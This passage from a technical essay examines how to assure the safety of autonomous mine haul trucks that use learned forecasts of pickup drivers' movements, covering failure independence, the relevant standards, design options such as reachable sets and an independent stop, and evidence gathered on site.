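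The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision of equipment in autonomous function* (2025) lists similar safeguards as inspection priorities, including mine layout, separation and collision avoidance. It does not list prediction as a separate safeguard.

The following example is for a pickup that crosses a truck's path. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative figure | Events that get this far |
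|---|---|---|
| A pickup driver enters a junction without giving way to a nearby truck | 20 times a year | 20 a year |
| The driver misses or ignores the warning in the cab | 1 in 5 | 4 a year |
| The control system's order to stop does not reach the truck | 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 years |
| The truck's own sensors and brakes do not stop it in time | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 years |

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, and the cab warning and the stop order do not, because both need the pickup's position report, which travels by radio. If every failure of the stop order comes from a radio outage, the warning fails every time the stop order does, so its 1 in 5 chance of failure no longer belongs in the calculation. The result is 20 × 1/100 × 1/20, or one collision in 100 years instead of 500.

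If the supplier adds a path predictor that fails one time in ten, multiplying the failure probabilities gives one collision in 5,000 years. But if the predictor also gets the pickup's position by radio, it fails in the same outages, and the true figure is still one in 100 years. A predictor that used the truck's lidar instead would keep working during a radio outage, but it would fail whenever the lidar missed the pickup, so it could not make up for missed detections.

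Ali and Punnekkat's *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation* describes the same weakness in an underground mine. If a driverless machine loses contact with the traffic system, the safety controller can no longer send it an emergency stop. One remedy is to treat a lost connection as a hazard, as the control system in Western Australia did in December 2019 when it placed safety bubbles around vehicles that had lost contact. But a bubble in the control system helps only if the order to stop can still reach the truck, so the truck should also stop by itself when its own link fails.

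A mine then has to compare the result with the risk it will tolerate. *Functional safety fault tree analysis of a model autonomous haulage system* (Miller, 2020) adapts the process in IEC 61508 to do this. The method is to set a maximum tolerable risk, estimate how likely the event is and work out how reliable the safety systems must be. If the mine in the example tolerated one collision in 1,000 years, its risk would be within a factor of two of the target under the simple calculation, but ten times too high with the radio outage included.

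### When a working model guesses wrong

Another difficulty is that the 1 in 20 figure for the truck's sensors and brakes covers both broken parts and working parts that give the wrong answer. Engineers have much better methods for dealing with broken parts.

Manufacturers can measure how often hardware fails. Brosque and Halder give the example of a computer that loses power, and they require the truck to detect the loss and stop. The truck can't detect a wrong forecast this way, because it looks just like a right one. A second computer running the same network would produce the same wrong forecast. A different network trained on the same recordings may also share the error, for example if the recordings didn't include drivers who avoid permission lines.

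To find coding errors, engineers check the program against a written specification. SafeAI's process includes independent reviews and tests that track which branches of the code have run. These checks are useful for ordinary software, but a typical neural network runs nearly the same lines of code for every input, so one test with one pickup can cover almost all of them. The network stores what it has learned in its numerical weights, and engineers have no specification for what each weight should be.

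Brosque and Halder's rules for the truck also show that a requirement can be wrong before anyone writes code. One rule says the truck must stay at least 20 metres from obstacles, but another has it begin a normal stop at 20 metres, so it will end up closer than the first rule allows. At the site's speed limit of 24 km/h, the truck in the earlier braking example, with its two-second delay, would need 28 metres to stop.

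Engineers could count dangerously wrong forecasts as failures and measure their rate. But to be 95% confident that such errors occur less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, a mine would need about 3 million hours of driving without such an error. A fleet of 50 trucks that each ran 6,000 hours a year would take ten years to reach that total, and a major update to the predictor would restart the count.

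### Standards for learned components

Four documents deal with parts of this problem. None of them sets binding requirements for a haul truck.

| Document | Written for | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | A search for situations in which a system without faults behaves dangerously |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Driverless vehicles, mainly on roads | A detailed guide to what a safety case should address |
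| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Any industry | Ways to classify and contain AI in or near a safety function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles | A process for AI safety, from training data to monitoring in use |

ISO 21448, the full standard that replaced the early specification Tiusanen and colleagues described, distinguishes hazardous situations that engineers know about from those they have yet to discover. Dust at a junction is a known hazard. Engineers probably didn't know that grader operators drive at trucks to make them stop until workers described the practice to Pascoe. The distinction would also apply to a mine, though its engineers would have to write their own catalogue of situations.

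UL 4600 requires developers to argue that the vehicle is safe, respond to long lists of possible gaps in the argument and have someone independent assess it. It does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. Developers must also define indicators that show whether the argument still holds once the vehicle is in use. At a mine, one indicator could be the share of pickup drivers who give way at each junction. If the argument assumed 99% and the share fell to 95%, five times as many drivers would be failing to give way.

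ISO/PAS 8800's treatment of data is useful because it would lead an assessor to ask whether the training set represented the conditions of use. The recordings that Li and colleagues used would poorly represent a mine like Jimblebar, because they contain no graders or dozers.

Of the four, only ISO/IEC TR 5469 clearly includes mining machinery in its scope, but it is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its most practical contribution is to distinguish AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only affects how often a safety system has to act.

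For SafeAI's truck, Brosque and Halder cite standards including ISO 17757 and ISO 13849, but none of these four. The closest match for a mine would be ISO 6135, the draft counterpart of ISO 21448 for earth-moving machinery. Until ISO finishes it, a mine can use parts of the road-vehicle documents, but it cannot claim that complying with them is enough to show that a learned predictor is safe.

### Three ways to use a forecast

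The amount of evidence a mine needs depends mostly on what it lets the forecast do.

#### Letting the forecast decide whether to brake

In the most ambitious design, the truck carries on when the predictor gives a low enough probability that the pickup will cross. This avoids needless stops, which saves time and reduces the risk of a slide on a wet ramp.

However, the predictor would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the simple safety envelope would stop the trucks 10,000 times a year, and the predictor cancels every stop because it estimates only a 1% chance that a pickup will cross. Even if that estimate is exactly right, about 100 pickups a year will cross in front of a truck that has not braked for them. To reduce this to one in 100 years, the average probability would have to be one in a million. Nobody can verify a probability that small with the 20 minutes of test driving that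 Li and colleagues had, or even with a year of it.

#### Smoother driving beneath an independent stop

A more modest design uses the forecast only to adjust speed, while a separate system with its own sensors and a simple rule stops the truck. If the predictor forecasts that a pickup will reach the junction, the truck might slow from 40 to 25 km/h. With the braking and delay from the earlier example, it could then stop in about 30 metres instead of 63. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the pickup will turn away, the truck keeps its speed and the separate system stops it, as it would today.

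Engineers can assess the stop system with established methods because it contains no learned forecast of the driver. But the predictor can increase the risk indirectly. If it lets trucks approach junctions faster, the stop system may have to act 200 times a year instead of 100. If the system fails once in every 1,000 activations, that means an average of one failure every five years instead of every ten. The mine can prevent this by allowing the forecast to reduce the truck's speed but never to raise it above the limit for that stretch of road.

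The design requires extra sensors and keeps many of the needless stops, but it recovers some production where slowing early prevents the truck from triggering the envelope. The two systems still share the brakes and the road surface, so the stop system cannot compensate for a flooded ramp.

#### Allowing for every position the pickup could reach

The truck can also avoid guessing what the driver will do. Reachable-set prediction calculates every position that a vehicle could physically occupy at a given time. If a pickup travels at speed v and its tyres limit any braking, turning or acceleration to a, then after t seconds it must be within

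½at² of the point vt straight ahead.

If a pickup is travelling at 20 km/h and its acceleration in any direction is limited to 4 m/s², it will be within 2 metres of where constant speed and heading would take it after one second, within 18 metres after three seconds and within 72 metres after six. These distances are the radii of a growing circle that contains every position the pickup could reach. Assuming a top speed removes part of the circle's far side, but this is valid only if drivers respect the speed limit. The truck always keeps enough room to stop before the circle reaches its path.

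This method needs no training data, and engineers can check the mathematics. If the truck has detected the pickup and the assumed limits are correct, a collision can happen only after the truck has stopped, whatever the pickup's driver intends. The method does not protect against a pickup hidden behind a stockpile unless the software also assumes one may be there.

The drawback is excessive caution, above all where roads have no lanes. If a truck 7 metres wide and a pickup 2 metres wide approach each other on a road 27 metres wide, each in the middle of its own half, there are 9 metres between their sides. Accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², the pickup could cross that gap in 2.1 seconds, while the truck needs more than nine seconds to react and stop from 40 km/h. The truck would therefore have to stop for every oncoming pickup. Driving at 20 km/h would not help, because the truck's two-second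 reaction delay alone would use up almost all of the 2.1 seconds.

On a public road, software can shrink a vehicle's reachable set, the area it could get to, by assuming that its driver stays in lane. A mine could assume that drivers keep to their half of the road, but the safety guarantee would not cover drivers who cross into the other half, and they cause the danger. Earth banks between lanes and islands at junctions are a better solution because they physically limit where a pickup can go. Reachable sets could therefore work well at a few permanent, carefully built junctions and badly on the open ground near a shovel.

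The independent stop depends less on the predictor than the other designs do. It could use reachable sets where banks keep them small, and a simpler envelope with a lower speed limit elsewhere.

### Scenario engineering

Teng and colleagues propose a broader method, scenario engineering, for developing and approving the whole driving system. It begins with software that extracts features from an entire scene, such as a truck, a shovel and the space between them, instead of from separate objects. Three further stages follow:

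1. **Intelligence and index.** Developers enlarge the training data, partly with simulated scenes, and check its quality. Six indices then measure the result, including one for safety.
2. **Calibration and certification.** Developers adjust the model until its output is as close as possible to the labelled driving commands, and an outside organisation certifies it.
3. **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that the system meets its specification and test it under real working conditions.

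An earlier version, *Scenarios Engineering driven Autonomous Transportation in Open-Pit Mines* (2023), set out the same stages without experiments. For the later paper, Teng and colleagues tested the approach at two Chinese coal mines. Winter temperatures at Baorixile fall to −50°C, and Haerwusu is windy and dusty. At both mines, people had to take over from the trucks much less often than with a conventional driving system. The trucks were still less efficient than expert human drivers, partly because remote experts had to step in at loading and dumping areas.

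The trials in real mines are good evidence that the driving software improved, but much weaker evidence that the method can assure safety. Fewer takeovers may mean fewer dangerous situations, but a truck that makes a mistake with high confidence may not prompt a takeover. The trials compared complete systems, so they do not show which stage helped, and they did not separately measure how well the software predicted what human drivers would do.

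The other stages are less developed. Teng and colleagues name a safety index but give no formula or pass mark for it. Their calibration brings the model closer to the commands in its training data, but does not show that pickups given a 5% chance of crossing do so 5% of the time. They report no certificate from an outside organisation. They suggest storing the certificate on a blockchain and give two criteria for it, that it should last and be unique, but neither concerns how the truck drives. A permanent certificate would also be unsuitable for a mine, where a junction may last only a month.

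### Evidence from the site

A mine could collect most of the evidence it needs by running the predictor on its trucks without connecting it to the brakes. The software would record each forecast, and engineers would later compare it with what the other vehicle did. A safety case would need at least:

- error rates for each intersection and type of vehicle, measured at the last moment when the truck could still have braked
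- every missed hazard, meaning a vehicle that entered the truck's path when the forecast had ruled this out, came too late or did not exist because nothing had detected the vehicle
- a comparison of forecast probabilities with how often vehicles actually crossed
- the number of unnecessary stops, and any slides they caused
- changes in how people drive once the predictor starts to control the trucks, which recordings from before that point cannot show

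Engineers can measure average errors fairly quickly. If a junction has 20 relevant encounters a day, they can collect 300 in about two weeks. If none of the 300 contains a serious error, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%.

Missed hazards take far longer to measure because most drivers give way. If one driver in 100 does not, the same junction produces one hazardous crossing every five days, and collecting 300 would take about four years. A junction that existed for a month would provide six. The mine would therefore have to combine results from similar junctions and add staged approaches with a dummy or virtual pickup. Its safety case would have to include the reasons for treating the junctions as similar enough, in sight lines, gradient and traffic, for results from one to apply to another.

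New roads can invalidate the hazard analysis as well as the test results. The SUCCESS Project Team warns that reviewing the control diagram and unsafe commands again after a quarry is reconfigured takes a great deal of work, and that a site may change from one day to the next. Standard designs would reduce this work, because engineers could analyse one type of T-junction thoroughly, then check that each new one has the same angle, banks and right-of-way rule.

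Engineers should retest the predictor after any change that could alter drivers' paths, such as a new approach road, a moved bank, a reversal of the main traffic flow or the arrival of a contractor with different vehicles. They could first replay recorded approaches on the new map, then observe live traffic with the predictor disconnected from the brakes. Under its change procedure, the mine could switch off the predictor at a junction as soon as a surveyor alters that junction on the map. The trucks would then use the simple envelope and a lower speed until the predictor passed its retest there. At a temporary junction, they might never use the predictor.
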